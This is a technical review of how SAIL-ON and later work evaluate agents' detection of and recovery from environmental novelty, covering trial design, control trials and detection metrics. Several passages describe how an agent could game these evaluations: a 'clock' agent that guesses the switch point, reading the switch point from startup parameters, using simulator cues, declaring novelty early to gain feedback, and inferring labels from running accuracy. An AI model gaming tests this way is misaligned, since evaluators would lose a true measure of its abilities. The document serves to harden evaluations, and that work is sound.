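# Measuring how quickly agents detect novelty and how well they recover from it

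## What these evaluations test and how SAIL-ON was organised

Novelty evaluations test how an artificial agent copes when its environment changes without warning. The evaluator lets the agent perform a task it already knows, then alters the rules, the objects or the other actors, and records whether the agent notices, how soon, and how much of its earlier performance it recovers. The most developed methods come from Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. Later work applies similar designs to newer systems. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), the agents are language models that operate a computer through its command line, and the undisclosed changes affect the software around them.

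### Three abilities in one game

Angry Birds is a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot and passes a level by destroying every pig in it. The levels also contain blocks of wood, stone and ice, which can be used to hit a pig indirectly, for instance by setting a round block rolling towards it. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) is a testbed built on this game. One of its changes is to add a pig or block in a colour the agent has not seen before. In the rolling levels the new object is pink, and the agent can pass only by making it roll.

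An agent can respond to this in three ways. Detection means reporting that the levels are no longer the kind it trained on. Characterisation means also stating what has changed, for example, that a new class of object has appeared and that it rolls. Accommodation means changing its behaviour to perform well again, here by aiming at the pink object; many authors call this "adaptation" or "reaction". *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) credits SAIL-ON with formally separating the three.

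Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, describe an agent that fails at all of them. It controls a simulated fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while staying out of range of two missile launchers. When the missiles' range increases, the agent does not recognise the change and keeps sending aircraft along the old course, where they are shot down.

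*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the main published overview of SAIL-ON, reports that some agents kept performing after a change without adapting, because their approach did not depend on the details that the novelty had altered. A good score after the change therefore doesn't prove that the agent noticed it, so evaluators have to measure detection separately.

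### What counts as a novelty

Most of this work uses the definition in DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), which defines a novelty as a situation that violates "implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. An explicit assumption is written down, such as the rule for how a rook moves. Implicit assumptions are harder to list. For example, the designer of a chess program may never have stated that the board has eight columns, yet the program may break on a board with nine.

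This definition of novelty includes many changes that hardly matter. Chadwick and colleagues imagine an agent whose model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km and which then meets one that flies 51 km. This is strictly novel but probably makes no difference to the mission, and they set such cases aside as "nuisance" novelties. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Recolouring both dark blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, lime green would change almost nothing. But Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, recolour only Boardwalk. Each property is then alone in its colour, so a player who owns either one can build on it immediately.

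Because assumptions are held by particular agents, novelty might be relative to the agent. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) argue that an agent-relative definition makes agents harder to compare, since two agents would face the same novelty only if they had identical past experience. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. SAIL-ON's trials in effect use both ideas. The evaluator specifies the novelty as a change to the environment, and keeps it out of the training material so that it should also be new to the agent.

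In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues explain how SAIL-ON's problem differs from similar ones in neighbouring fields. Anomaly detection looks for individual items that do not fit, such as a fraudulent payment, and the order of the items usually doesn't matter. In SAIL-ON, once a novelty arrives, every later instance contains it. Research on concept drift and change detection deals with ordered streams of data, but typically with several gradual shifts in one stream, whereas a SAIL-ON trial contains a single abrupt change. Kejriwal and Thomas add that their novelties are structural rather than distributional. A new kind of building in Monopoly, for example, is not a change in how often familiar events occur, and the agent sees too few examples of it for many statistical methods to work.

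Langley, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, turned these ideas into a problem statement. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, specified what the agent has and what it must find:

- Given: an agent architecture, expertise that supports acceptable performance in a range of environments, and limited experience with an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade that performance.
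- Find: when the changes occurred, and what revised expertise will make performance acceptable again.

Langley's example is an underwater vehicle designed for shallow coastal water. It strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, the sonar returns distorted echoes and chemicals from a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. The vehicle cannot use ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) because it cannot make millions of practice runs there. It has to monitor its surroundings for surprises, diagnose which part of its expertise is wrong and repair that part, while still carrying out the mission. Langley also assumes the changes are reasonably stable, so lasting revisions are worth making.

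This statement is narrower than DARPA's definition because it covers only changes that degrade performance, while an assumption can also fail harmlessly or to the agent's advantage. In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built one of the SAIL-ON agents, divide novelties into opportunities, impediments and irrelevancies. The distinction matters for evaluation because an agent that waits for its score to fall before suspecting a change will miss the opportunities.

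### Why DARPA started the program

At the launch in February 2019, program manager Ted Senator made the case for SAIL-ON with a game of chess whose rules change halfway through. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), Senator asked how an AI system would detect that the board had grown, or that rooks could now move like bishops. Self-driving cars had improved by learning from tens of millions of miles on roads with known rules, but Senator thought it impractical to collect comparable data for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory. A system would instead have to recognise that the world had changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and then update its model of the world. SAIL-ON's main metrics cover detection and task performance, but none directly measures how well a system updates its model.

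A month later, DARPA's call for proposals criticised expert systems as brittle and costly to keep up to date. It also noted that AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, had learned from huge numbers of games whose rules never varied. DARPA further complained that the people who developed a solution usually also invented the novelties used to test it. Holder and colleagues explain that when designer and evaluator are the same person, the novelty is not really unanticipated, the experiment misrepresents what the agent can do in an open world, and over-engineered systems go on to fail in deployment. For example, a designer who knows that gravity in Angry Birds is about to flip can write a routine for flipped gravity, so the test measures the designer's foresight instead of the agent's ability to handle novelty.

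SAIL-ON separated the evaluators from the agent designers, who knew neither the test novelties nor the schemes for generating them. DARPA also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder to succeed with tricks specific to one game. According to Musliner and colleagues, the simulator developers did show designers a very small set of example novelties of different types, but then ran the evaluation on "unrevealed" ones. Musliner's team calls this single-blind testing, while Kejriwal and Thomas, on the evaluators' side, call it "double-blind". "Single-blind" seems more accurate, since the evaluators knew which novelties they had injected. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy makes the results difficult for peer reviewers to verify.

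### Teams, phases and domains

DARPA divided the work into three technical areas. Teams in the first built the test domains and their novelty generators, programs that produce novel versions of a domain. They also maintained a shared classification of novelties. Teams in the second built the agents. In the third, a government team from federally funded research centres and government laboratories was to validate the agents independently and try them on a military application. The plan allowed one generator team per domain and required each domain to serve at least two agent teams. Each agent was to be tested in multiple domains, but not necessarily all of them. DARPA selected ten agent design teams and six evaluation teams.

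The 42-month schedule had an 18-month first phase to set up infrastructure and initial capabilities, followed by two 12-month phases. Holder and colleagues count three major evaluations, each adding types of novelty and domains. By the end, every agent had to handle all the novelty types in three domains plus the military one. Until the final phase, the evaluators did not expect agents to characterise novelties in a language agreed between the agent and domain teams.

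The five interactive domains were Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In these domains the agent acts, sees the result and can experiment when something looks odd. It cannot experiment in the perceptual domains, image recognition and activity recognition. When an agent meets an unfamiliar class of image, it depends on feedback from the evaluator, such as the correct labels for some of the novel images.

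### The novelty hierarchy

A program that promised to test agents on novelty in general needed some way of sampling it. Senator's first scheme had nine types, and DARPA invited applicants to correct it. A working group then revised it several times; Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain*, list contributors from seventeen organisations. The final version has eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

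| Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things with no will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Entities with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Dynamic behaviour affecting several entities | Capturing a piece also costs the agent a piece |
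| Environment | Elements independent of specific entities | All pieces advance one square every three turns |
| Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly wills | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Object, agent and action novelties concern single entities. Relation and interaction novelties concern several entities at once, and the remaining types fall under "complex phenomena". Within any type, the new element may be a class, an attribute or a representation. In Angry Birds, for example, a fan that blows objects sideways is a new agent, while inverted gravity is a change of environment.

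Phase 1 tested the agents on the object type, phase 2 extended the tests down the list as far as interactions, and phase 3 added the remaining types. Chadwick and colleagues warn that detection, characterisation and accommodation do not necessarily get harder further down the list. Some novelties fit more than one type. The working group's definitions stayed informal until Molineaux and colleagues wrote logical tests for them, conceding that some practitioners might reasonably disagree with the result.

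The goals row of the hierarchy has soft boundaries. It refers to the goals of other agents, and Chadwick and colleagues say that changing the tested agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment. But a new way of winning at chess, such as capturing all the opponent's pawns in Senator's launch example, would normally apply to both players. An evaluator using the hierarchy has to decide whether to allow such changes and, if so, whether to tell the agent what now counts as success.

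### The baseline agent and the meaning of a positive

SAIL-ON put two agents through the same trials. Each trial was a sequence of normal instances (games, levels or images, depending on the domain) followed, from a point unknown to the agent, by instances that all contained the same novelty. The novelty-aware agent was the one under test. The baseline agent had state-of-the-art performance on the normal task and was trained on the same normal data, but had no mechanism for handling novelty.

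A score after the change is hard to interpret without the baseline. If an agent's win rate drops from 80% to 50%, the new game may be harder for everyone, or the agent may be playing it badly. A baseline that drops to 20% under the same change shows how the agent would have done if it had carried on as before. The comparison is also useful before the change, when the novelty-aware agent should do at least as well as the baseline; otherwise, its readiness for novelty has made it worse at normal play. DARPA prepared for this from the outset by asking for domains that already had an AI solution with known performance.

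To score detection, Pinto and colleagues label each instance by whether the world has changed. Every instance after the novelty is introduced is a positive and every instance before it is a negative, however unusual the instance looks. In Monopoly, for example, a very unlikely run of dice rolls before the change is still a negative, while a game played after the change is a positive even if the new element never comes into play.

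Suppose a trial has 20 normal games followed by 30 novel ones, and the agent first declares novelty at game 24 and keeps to that judgement. The 20 normal games are true negatives, because the agent raised no alarm. Games 21 to 23 are false negatives, because the agent had not yet detected the change, and the remaining 27 are true positives. If the agent had instead declared novelty at game 15, games 15 to 20 would be false positives, but all 30 novel games would count as true positives, three more than before, even though nothing had changed when the agent raised the alarm.

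## Designing the trial

A trial should show when the agent noticed the change and how well it performed afterwards. An agent can look good on both measures without handling novelty, for example because it practised on the changed game or guessed when the change would come. Most of the rules below prevent this. Pinto and colleagues describe the protocol most fully. They wrote it for any domain and tried it in Angry Birds.

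### Training and the normal instances

Before the trial, the agent trains only on normal instances. Pinto and colleagues also assume that no instance could belong to both the normal and the changed world; otherwise, a good score after the change might only reflect practice. Designers can still prepare for novelty in other ways. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes OTACON, an agent that infers a resident's activity from motion and door sensors. Its developers invented mock novelties to tune how often it retrains, which seems fair because they knew nothing about the real ones.

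Apart from the novelty, the training tasks should match the test tasks. In NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues train an agent on normal rolling levels if the trial will use rolling levels. An agent trained on falling objects would face both a new type of task and the novelty, and the evaluator could not tell which one it had failed to handle.

The trial opens with more normal instances, which the agent attempts once each in a fixed order. These let the evaluator measure the agent's normal score and identify detectors that react to noise. In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) used a three-dimensional CartPole in which balls fly around the arena. Their first comparison detector, which modelled normal variation with a bell curve, raised a false alarm in every trial. The novelty came after 20 to 40 normal episodes. If there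 had been only one or two, the fault might have gone unnoticed.

The number of normal instances before the novelty affects the score. An agent with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each instance has a 60% chance of getting through 10 normal instances without one, but only a 13% chance of getting through 40. Evaluators comparing two agents should therefore give both the same trials.

### Hiding the switch

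If the novelty always starts at the same point, the agent doesn't need to detect it. By default, the generator software that WSU (Washington State University) released for CartPole and ViZDoom starts the novelty after 30% of the trial. A 200-episode trial would therefore always begin with 60 normal episodes, and a designer who knew this could program the agent to declare novelty at episode 61.

SAIL-ON's evaluators generally varied the switch point, but often within a narrow range. For Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas kept the number of normal games secret from the agent designers and varied it only slightly between trials. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, who built one of the competing agents, describe a wider range in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). In their account, the novelty could start in any of a trial's 100 games.

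If the number of normal levels before the novelty varies only within a narrow range, an agent can still guess when to declare it. In Pinto and colleagues' experiment, each trial opens with 10 to 20 normal levels. A "clock" agent that ignored the game and always declared novelty at level 21 would never raise a false alarm or miss a novelty. If every length from 10 to 20 is equally likely, an average of five novel levels would pass before it declared. That delay is shorter than seven of the eight that Pinto and colleagues report, each for a real agent paired with a novelty.

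An agent can also exploit the range more subtly, because the novelty becomes more likely to start with each day that passes without it. In the smart-home trials, where each instance is a day of sensor data, the novelty starts on a uniformly random day from 30 to 50. The chance that it starts on day 30 is 1 in 21. If it hasn't started before day 45, the chance that it starts that day is 1 in 6, and if it hasn't started before day 50, it is certain to start then. Giving the novelty the same small chance of starting at every instance would remove this clue, but some trials would then have very few normal instances and others a great many.

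The software can also reveal the switch point. In DARPA SAIL-ON's *Protocol API*, an agent's startup parameters include the number of pre-novelty batches. If an evaluator enters the true number, the agent can read the switch point from it, so a guaranteed minimum would be safer. Kejriwal and Thomas mention that an agent could also pick up syntactic cues from the simulator instead of watching the game, and they trust the agents' designers not to use such cues. They also run each agent before the formal evaluation to check that it doesn't crash, since a crash caused by an unfamiliar data field has little to do with novelty.

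### Keeping the novelty in place

The novelty stays until the end of the trial, so the agent has time to learn and the evaluator can follow its recovery. If the world returned to normal after one odd instance, an agent could do well by ignoring it, and there would be no recovery to measure.

The novelty can persist but vary from game to game. In one of Kejriwal and Thomas's designs, the simulator draws the number of dice, between three and five, from a fixed distribution at the start of each game. An agent will cope if it has learned to count the dice, but will soon be wrong again if it has only memorised "three dice".

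If each trial has only one novelty, the evaluator can tell which change caused a drop in score. Holder and colleagues leave combinations of novelties in smart homes to future work.

Evaluators also need to agree on which instance counts as the first novel one. Kejriwal and Thomas define the first *k* games as the normal phase, but in their example, where *k* = 10, the novelty is already present in game 10. An agent that declares novelty in that game has detected it immediately according to the example but raised a false alarm according to the definition. Recording the index of the first novel instance avoids the problem.

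### Recording each instance and resetting the agent

Pinto and colleagues record the agent's task score at every instance, along with the probability the agent assigns to the world having changed. The agent also states a threshold, and any probability above it counts as a declaration of novelty. Unlike average scores from before and after the switch, this complete record lets the evaluator locate the moment of detection, plot the recovery and later test how the results would change under another threshold.

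The record of detection can be coarser. In Monopoly, the agent sends only a yes-or-no signal. In the image and video domains of DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, the agent processes small batches and returns, for each batch, a probability that the world has changed. It also scores each item against the known classes and a single "unknown" class. The evaluator can tell in which batch the agent detected novelty, but not at which image.

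At the end of the trial, the agent returns to the state it was in after training. It may learn without limit within a trial but carries nothing over to the next. Pinto and colleagues run 50 trials with each novelty. Without a reset, the novelty would be new to the agent only in the first of them. The agent could also learn when the switch tends to come. WSU's instructions leave the reset to the agent, which should save its model after training and reload it before each trial. An evaluator who doesn't want to depend on this could restart the agent from a stored copy.

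### Control trials

A control trial is as long as the others but contains no novelty. It shows how the agent behaves when there is nothing to detect. The period before the novelty appears in other trials is too short to replace a control trial.

Suppose an agent raises an alarm at random on 1% of levels. It has an 86% chance of raising no alarm during 15 normal levels, and then a 63% chance of raising at least one during 100 novel levels. It will therefore score a correct detection in about 55% of trials, although it cannot tell a novel level from a normal one. In a control trial of 115 normal levels, it would raise a false alarm 69% of the time.

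Control trials, which have no novelty, also help the evaluator distinguish recovery from practice. An agent that keeps learning may improve over 100 levels even if nothing changes, and a baseline agent that doesn't learn will not reveal this. If the agent improves as much in the control trials as it does after the novelty, the evaluator has no evidence that it adapted to the change.

SAIL-ON does not appear to have used control trials. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know exactly one change will occur in each trial, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that every Monopoly trial contained a novelty. The row labelled "None" in their results, with a win rate of 76.48%, covers the games before the novelty in ordinary trials. The smart-home evaluators did not tell the agent whether a novelty would occur, but one always did. WSU's software has a setting for "level-0 novelty", which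 may have been a no-novelty condition, but the published CartPole3D and smart-home results include no such trials.

For one group of novelties, Boult and colleagues' agent declared novelty in only one of 30 trials (3%). They report a mean delay of 5.10 episodes. A single delay has to be a whole number of episodes, so they must have averaged one delay of 153 episodes over all 30 trials. An alarm that late could easily be due to chance, and there is no way to tell without control trials.

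### Feedback

To recover, an agent needs feedback on how well it is doing. In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA left the details open and asked each team to state what feedback its system needed and when, and to explain how it would keep that need small.

In interactive domains, the agent gets feedback from the results of its actions, but in perceptual domains, including the smart homes, the evaluator must supply feedback and decide how much to give. According to the DARPA SAIL-ON software documentation, an agent in the image and video domains submits its results for a batch and can then request labels for particular examples, or feedback on its detection or characterisation of them. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) similarly splits each round of testing into a phase before feedback and a phase after it. This order matters because an agent that saw the labels first could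 copy them.

The smart-home evaluators added a rule that the agent learns whether its classifications are correct only after it has declared novelty. Holder and colleagues point out that an agent could otherwise delay its declaration to avoid false alarms. Under this rule, an agent that delays must go without the information it needs to recover.

The rule also makes the recovery score depend on detection. Suppose the novelty begins on day 41 of a 200-day trial, and two agents learn equally well from feedback. One declares novelty on day 46 and gets about 155 days of feedback, while the other declares it on day 121 and gets about 80. The second agent will have a lower average score over the novel days because it detected the novelty later. An agent that never declares novelty gets no feedback. To separate recovery from detection, SAIL-ON also ran trials in which the evaluator told the agent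 when the novelty had begun. In Angry Birds, the agent sees the result of its shot whether or not it has declared novelty, so its recovery score doesn't depend on detection in this way. Recovery scores from the two kinds of domain are therefore not directly comparable.

Agents also have an incentive to declare novelty too early, because an agent that declares it on day 1 gets feedback for the whole trial, even though it fails the detection test. Evaluators will notice this only if they report detection and recovery side by side.

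In describing the rule, Holder and colleagues also write that the environment gives the agent its running accuracy after every prediction, but the agent can use this to work out whether each answer was right. If it has 8 correct answers out of 10, its accuracy will go from 80% to 82% if the next answer is right and to 73% if it is wrong. For the rule to work, the evaluator has to withhold the running accuracy as well.

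### Novelties the agent can ignore

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) formally defines nuisance novelties, which Chadwick and colleagues set aside as unimportant. The definition uses regret, a measure of how far an outcome falls short of the ideal. A novelty is a nuisance if world-based and agent-based measures of regret clearly disagree.

The disagreement can go either way. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* gives the example of a sensor that someone knocks over, so that the picture is rotated. The activities are the same as ever, but the agent keeps reporting new ones. Boult and colleagues deal with the opposite case, in which the world has changed substantially and the agent performs as before. They define the agent's regret as the share of time for which it fails to balance the pole, and call the agent robust if

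|regret with the novelty − mean normal regret| < 2 × standard deviation of normal regret.

A novelty is a nuisance if the agent is robust but the world's regret has moved by more than two standard deviations. For example, if normal regret averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the agent is robust if its regret is between 0.10 and 0.30. Boult and colleagues recommend taking the normal figures from a near-optimal agent, since a poor agent would set too low a standard.

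Nuisance novelties can distort the results. Boult and colleagues' agent detected all the novelties in the agent and action categories, but only 3% of those in the relation category and 1% in the interaction category. It was robust in at least 98% of trials in those last two categories. The average detection rate across all four categories is about 51%, which understates how well the agent detected novelties in the categories where performance suffered.

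Evaluators should keep some novelties that leave the score unchanged and report them separately, because an agent may be able to benefit from them. In one smart-home novelty, sensors that had produced no data begin to work. An agent can carry on as before without loss, but it could do better by retraining with the extra data. OTACON adapts only when its performance has fallen, which protects it from nuisances but also makes it miss this opportunity.

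Labels such as "easy" and "hard" need similar care. In the smart-home trials, they describe how hard a novelty is to adapt to, and Holder and colleagues note that the harder novelties tend to be easier to detect because they disrupt performance more. Similarly, in CartPole3D, Boult and colleagues' agent took about 15 episodes to detect the "easy" action novelties and 4 to detect the "hard" ones.

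### Novelties that raise or lower the achievable score

Some changes make the task easier or harder for every agent. Pinto and colleagues compare the best score an agent could achieve after the change with the baseline agent's score before it. The novelty is a bonus if the best achievable score is higher, a hazard if it is lower, and neutral if the two are about equal.

Suppose the baseline passes 60% of normal levels. If a hazard limits even the best agent to 40%, an agent that passes 38% has adapted almost perfectly but appears to have lost a third of its ability. With a bonus, the baseline might pass 75% without changing how it plays, so an agent that also passes 75% has shown no adaptation. Agents will therefore seem less adaptable than they are if the test set is mostly hazards, and more adaptable than they are if it is mostly bonuses.

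The best achievable score is usually unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate it. Gamage and colleagues had people play the NovPhy levels, which at least showed that a player could adapt to the novelties.

Testing each novelty beforehand also shows whether the task still works. In one Monopoly novelty, every property except Boardwalk and Park Place turns green. If different players own those two, neither will sell, and the $200 each player collects per lap can keep the game going forever. The win rate is then meaningless unless the evaluator limits the length of the game. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues mention a maximum of three hours per game.

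### NovPhy's solution-path rule

Gamage and colleagues want novelties that an agent cannot avoid. They divide a solution into three phases: the immediate effect of the agent's action, the events that follow, and the interaction that completes the task. In bowling, these are the throw, the roll and the collision with the pins. Each novelty must affect at least one phase of every possible solution. A slippery lane meets this requirement because the ball has to roll along it.

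They also pair each novel task with a normal one that is solved by a different sequence of physical interactions, so the old solution stops working at the switch. If the agent passes the novel levels, it must have found a new solution, which makes this a strong test of adaptation.

Detection is trivial when the change breaks the agent's usual solution, as Gamage and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent only has to notice that the solution has stopped working. They suggest separate detection trials in which the same solution works before and after the change, but they did not include any because adaptation was their main interest. An evaluator who wants to measure both detection and adaptation needs both kinds of trial.

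### A specimen protocol

Pinto and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of the scale. The design in the right-hand column below keeps its main features but widens the range of switch points and adds control trials.

| Element | Pinto and colleagues | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Normal levels only | Normal levels only |
| Normal levels at the start | 10–20 | 10–50, all lengths equally likely |
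| Novel levels | 100 | 100 |
| Novelties | 18 | 18, including bonus, neutral and hazard |
| Trials per novelty | 50 | 50 |
| Control trials | None | 100, each with 110–150 normal levels |
| What the agent knows | One change will occur | At most one change will occur |
| Record at each level | Score and probability of change | Score and probability of change |
| Between trials | Agent resets | Evaluator restores a stored copy |
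| Total trials per agent | 900 | 1,000 |
| Approximate levels per agent | 103,500 | 130,000 |

The evaluator randomly mixes the control trials with the others. Pinto and colleagues averaged three competition agents for their baseline, so testing one new agent in the revised version takes about 520,000 levels in all. The clock agent would have to wait until level 51 to be sure to avoid false alarms in the novelty trials. Its average delay would rise from 5 levels to 20, and it would raise a false alarm in all 100 control trials.

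## Scoring correct detections and false alarms

In any trial, an agent may declare novelty only after the change, declare it too early, or never declare it. Evaluators need to know how often each happens, because an agent that raises false alarms needs a different fix from one that misses the change.

### Correctly detected trials and false-positive trials

SAIL-ON's main detection score is the share of correctly detected trials (CDT). Pinto and colleagues count a trial as correctly detected if the agent declares novelty on at least one novel instance and on no normal one. Write TP and FP for the numbers of true and false positives in a trial. Then:

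CDT = (trials with FP = 0 and TP > 0) ÷ (all trials)

WDT = (trials with FP > 0) ÷ (all trials)

Pinto and colleagues use WDT for the percentage of wrongly detected trials, which SAIL-ON calls the percentage of false-positive trials. The remaining trials are misses, in which the agent never declares novelty. If an agent detects the change correctly in 40 of 50 trials, raises a false alarm in 6 and misses the change in 4, its CDT is 80%, its WDT is 12% and its miss rate is 8%.

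The three shares must add up to 1, so readers can quickly check published tables. For one detector, Holder and colleagues report a CDT of 0.865 and a false-positive share of 0.144, which add up to 1.009. They ran 90 trials, and 77 correct detections plus 13 false alarms would give 0.856 and 0.144, so they probably swapped two digits in the CDT.

The CDT formula in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, part of the documentation for the program's scoring software, counts a trial if the agent declares novelty anywhere in the novel part, even after an earlier false alarm. An agent that declared novelty on the first instance of every trial and never withdrew the declaration would have a CDT of 100% under this formula and 0% under Pinto and colleagues'.

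The software seems to follow the stricter rule. A function in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.image_classification* compares a single detection point with the point where the novelty began, so it can mark a trial as correct or early but not both. A helper function in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.utils* finds the first instance at which the agent's probability reaches the threshold. If the evaluator uses that instance as the detection point, an early alarm rules out a correct detection. Gamage and colleagues and Holder and colleagues also require no earlier alarm. The Monopoly evaluators did too, and called the score "novelty detection accuracy".

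Evaluators also have to distinguish when an agent declares novelty from when it estimates the novelty began. OTACON, the smart-home agent, estimates the starting day after it detects a change. Suppose the novelty starts on day 41, and the agent declares it on day 60 but dates it to day 38. This is a correct detection with a small dating error, because the agent raised no alarm before day 41. An evaluator who scored the estimated date would record a false alarm.

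### Why ordinary classification scores mislead

Since every instance is either normal or novel, an evaluator could treat detection as ordinary classification. Accuracy is the share of all instances that the agent labels correctly. Recall is the share of novel instances that it labels as novel, and precision is the share of its "novel" labels that are correct. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal instances that the agent labels as normal.

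The table below applies these scores to a single trial with 15 normal levels followed by 100 novel ones.

| Agent's behaviour | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declares novelty | 0.13 | 0.50 | Undefined | 0.00 | Undefined | No |
| Declares it on every level | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | No |
| Declares it 5 levels too early, then keeps to it | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | No |
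| Misses 40 novel levels, then declares it and keeps to it | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes |

Only the last agent detects the change correctly, yet it scores below the agent with the early alarm on everything except precision. The early alarm leads to five mislabeled levels, while the late detection leads to 40. The scores also depend on the mix of normal and novel levels. With 100 normal levels instead of 15, the accuracy of the agent that declares novelty on every level would fall from 0.87 to 0.50, though its behavior would be the same. Balanced accuracy removes that effect, but it gives 0.50 both to an agent that always declares novelty and to one that never does.

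Another problem with precision is that it is undefined when an agent never declares novelty. Pinto and colleagues leave the average across trials undefined if this happens in even one trial. The software in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics* enters zero instead, so an agent that never declares novelty gets the same precision as one whose alarms are all false.

Pinto and colleagues show the effect on real results from two Angry Birds agents. The last column here follows from the two before it.

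| Agent and novelty | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Recall | CDT | WDT | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 1 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B, novelty 8 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| A, novelty 18 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| B, novelty 7 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| A, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
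| B, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agent A correctly detected novelty 1 in none of its trials, while Agent B correctly detected novelty 8 in 54% of its trials, yet Agent A's accuracy was slightly higher. Agent A's recall on novelty 1 was 0.10, but all its true positives came from trials in which it had already raised a false alarm. Agent A on novelty 18 and Agent B on novelty 7 had identical accuracy, balanced accuracy and recall, although their CDTs were 30 percentage points apart. Both agents had an accuracy of 0.93 on novelty 15, which does not reveal that Agent A raised a false alarm in 16% of its trials.

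Pinto and colleagues chose these cases to make their point, so the table doesn't show how often the scores are misleading in practice. The same arithmetic applies to any trial in which the novelty stays until the end.

### Misses and false alarms

CDT alone doesn't show how an agent fails. When Holder and colleagues switched on extra sensors in a smart home, OTACON had a CDT of 0.167, while the Drift Detection Method (DDM), a standard technique that monitors a classifier's errors for a rise, had a CDT of 0.189. Both scores are similarly low, but OTACON missed the novelty in 75 of the 90 trials and never raised a false alarm, while DDM raised a false alarm in 72 and missed the novelty in only one. Missing such a harmless novelty had little effect, but if DDM had controlled when the classifier retrained, it would have triggered needless retraining in 72 trials.

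Other misses may do just as little harm. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that detected 73.8% of the novelties in an independent evaluation. Its win rate did not always fall in the games where it missed them, which suggests that some of those novelties required no change in play.

Without the false-positive share, readers can't tell why an agent failed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that their Monopoly agent correctly detected 90% of "easy" attribute novelties, such as changed rents, but only 40% of "easy" class novelties, such as new kinds of property. The remaining 60% could be misses, in which case the agent needs to monitor more of the game, or false alarms, in which case it needs to be more cautious.

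False alarms can also make a novelty look hard to detect. Holder and colleagues tested another detector, the Incremental Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (IncKS), which checks for shifts in the distribution of the sensor data. Its CDT was 0.889 when data from a different resident replaced some or all of the original resident's, but only 0.289 when the day's activities ran faster. IncKS never missed either novelty, so the difference comes entirely from false alarms, which it raised in 11% of the trials with the different resident and 71% of those with the faster activities.

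These alarms came before the novelty, so the novelty can't have caused them. Their rate varied with the home that supplied the data. In the home with the faster activities, where Holder and colleagues tested four types of novelty, IncKS raised false alarms in 63% to 78% of trials, compared with 9% to 14% for the three types they tested in the two homes used for the different resident. A low CDT in the home with the faster activities therefore reflects how irregular that home looked on normal days more than it reflects the novelty.

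An evaluator can remove most of this effect by dividing CDT by 1 − WDT. This gives the detection rate among trials in which the agent reached the novelty without a false alarm. For IncKS, the rate is 100% for both novelties. The figure for the faster activities is still hard to interpret, because a detector with so many false alarms would often raise an alarm by chance during 150 or more novel days.

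### False alarms and the length of the normal phase

Pinto and colleagues write that CDT is independent of the number of normal and novel instances. This is true of the formula, in which neither number appears, but not of the score an agent can expect, since a longer normal phase spoils more trials. If the chance of a false alarm on each normal instance is *q*, independently of the others, the share of trials with at least one false alarm after *n* normal instances is

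1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

For an agent with a 1% chance per instance, the results are:

| Normal instances | Trials with a false alarm | Highest possible CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
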